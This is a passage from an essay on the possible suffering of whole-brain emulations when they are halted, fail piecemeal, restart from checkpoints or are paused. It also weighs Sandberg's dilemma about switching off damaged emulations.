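A clean halt has no dying phase. The emulation's neurons don't run short of oxygen, so nothing triggers a surge or a wave of depolarisation, and there is no step in which the emulation could feel its activity fade. It would probably feel neither the terror nor the peace that some survivors describe, though it might be afraid beforehand if it knew the halt was coming.

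The virtual body is the main exception. If the body's software stops before the brain does, the emulation loses the signals from its lungs and could feel as if it were suffocating. Developers should therefore halt the brain first or stop both together.

Piecemeal failure is more like dying, but less so than it may seem. In most of Dreier's patients, activity stopped everywhere at once. The macaque in *Cardiac arrest from exsanguination of nemestrus macaque monkey causes electrical silencing* is a closer comparison, because its cortex fell silent step by step as waves of depolarisation crossed it. But each wave moved through neighbouring tissue, whereas a machine's parts can fail in any order.

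The order in which an emulation's machines fail could decide whether it suffers. If the machines that simulate the arousal systems fail first, it may lose consciousness and feel nothing after that. If the inhibitory neurons fail first, it may have a terrifying seizure. It might also stay awake while losing its sight, its speech and then its understanding of what is happening.

How long this lasts for the emulation depends on its speed. If machines fail over the course of an hour, an emulation running at one six-hundredth of normal speed experiences six seconds of it, while one running at 100 times normal speed experiences more than four days. Most simulators already halt the whole run as soon as one machine fails, which would avoid this.

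Numerical errors that spread quickly are probably less dangerous, because a few milliseconds of wild firing are too short for terror to develop. The exception is an error that stays in a fear circuit and keeps it overactive.

### Whether a halted emulation can suffer

If experience depends on carrying out a computation, stopping an emulation in agony seems to end the agony. A checkpoint on a disk computes nothing, so on this view a file that records a terrified brain contains no terror.

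Integrated information theory implies that inactive parts of a system can still contribute to consciousness if they are able to respond. A machine with circuits physically wired like a brain might therefore feel something while idle. But the theory gives no reason to worry about a halted program on an ordinary computer or a file on a disk.

The objection has less bearing on what happens after a pause. Every digital emulation stops briefly between time steps, and it can't tell whether the next step comes a microsecond or a year later. If developers pause an emulation in pain and resume it a year later, its pain continues as though there had been no pause. The pause prevents further suffering only if they repair the fault causing the pain before resuming, or never resume.

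Surgeons do something similar to a living brain during certain operations on the aorta. They cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, halt the circulation, and later restart it. Patients usually wake with their old memories intact, which suggests that a person can survive a complete break in electrical activity. But the cooled brain still has some chemical activity, so it is less inert than a checkpoint.

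### Restarting from a bad checkpoint

Reloading a checkpoint restores the emulation to the state it was in when the software saved it. An emulation saved during a panic attack wakes up panicking. It can't remember earlier restarts, so it can't get used to them, but it also can't dread the next one.

Operators often set software to restart automatically after a crash. Suppose a terrifying seizure begins one minute after a checkpoint and crashes the run two minutes later. If reloading takes another two minutes, the cycle repeats every five minutes. Left alone at normal speed for a 60-hour weekend, it would repeat 720 times:

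$$720 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}440 \text{ minutes}$$

The emulation would have spent 24 hours in terror, and its last memory would still be of a calm moment before the first seizure.

Developers can prevent this fairly easily. They could allow at most one automatic restart, from an older checkpoint, and have the software stop and alert someone if the run fails again. They could also keep a checkpoint from a time when the emulation said it was comfortable. Engineers often need to debug a crash, but they can examine a saved state without running it, and can sometimes reproduce the error in a small group of neurons.

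Restoring an emulation from a calm checkpoint doesn't undo suffering that has already happened. Live Science reports that Sandberg considers it an open question whether an emulation could ethically volunteer for very painful experiments, knowing that researchers would delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. The restored emulation would remember agreeing to the experiment but not the pain, which the deleted copy would have felt in full.

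### Whether an exact repetition adds anything

Some people would say that only the first of the 720 seizures matters, so the weekend contains two minutes of terror. They would argue that if an experience is just a pattern of computation, running the same pattern again creates no new experience. The emulation can't tell the first run from the last, and the later runs contain no thought or feeling that was absent from the first.

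On this view, someone who had run an emulation in agony could run it again a million times without doing any further harm. But if a single spike differed in a way that slightly changed the experience, the new run would count in full. It seems very unlikely that such a small difference could matter so much. Bostrom's argument that two identical brains have two experiences also counts against the view, although his main example involves brains that exist at the same time.

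Exact repetition may also be rare in practice, because a different random number or an outside signal could change the run. Some simulators may still be able to repeat a run exactly. CerebroSim, for example, schedules its calculations deterministically, which removes one source of variation.

Even someone who finds the view plausible should worry about restart loops. If there is a 50 percent chance that repetitions add nothing, the expected suffering over the weekend is

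$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1{,}440 = 721 \text{ minutes}$$

That is about half of the total if every repetition counts, and still 12 hours of terror.

### Sandberg's dilemma

Switching off an emulation that nobody can repair may be the only way to relieve its suffering, but Sandberg points out that it may also be wrong. He argues that if it would be wrong to switch off life support for a person in the same condition, it is wrong to switch off the emulation. BioEdge quotes him as saying that developers could end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources, teach them nothing new and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

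The argument depends on what doctors may do for the person. They often withdraw life support when a patient has no prospect of recovery, as they did for all nine of Dreier's patients. The argument also depends on whether being conscious is good for the patient. Kahane and Savulescu, in *Brain damage and the moral significance of consciousness*, question the assumption that evidence of consciousness gives a strong reason to keep someone alive. If a patient is in constant distress, such evidence may be a reason to let them die.

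Developers, unlike doctors, can also pause their patient, keep the checkpoint and wait for a better repair. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it ends experience irreversibly, and that an emulation can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad, such as losing the memories formed since its last backup. A paused emulation need not lose even those memories. If an emulation is suffering and nobody can relieve it quickly, pausing it therefore seems clearly better than letting it run.

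If nobody ever finds a cure for a stored emulation, its permanent pause differs little from death. As long as the checkpoint exists, someone might also run it without fixing the fault. Deleting it removes that risk but also any hope of recovery. Before the scan, a volunteer could choose between storage and deletion, and decide how long the developers should keep looking for a cure.

The hardest case may be an emulation that is badly damaged but content. It might be confused, unable to form new memories and expensive to run, yet enjoy its days and ask to continue. Stopping it would relieve no suffering, and instructions the person gave before the scan might conflict with what the emulation wants now. Developers who aren't prepared to care for such an emulation for years should think hard about whether to start one.
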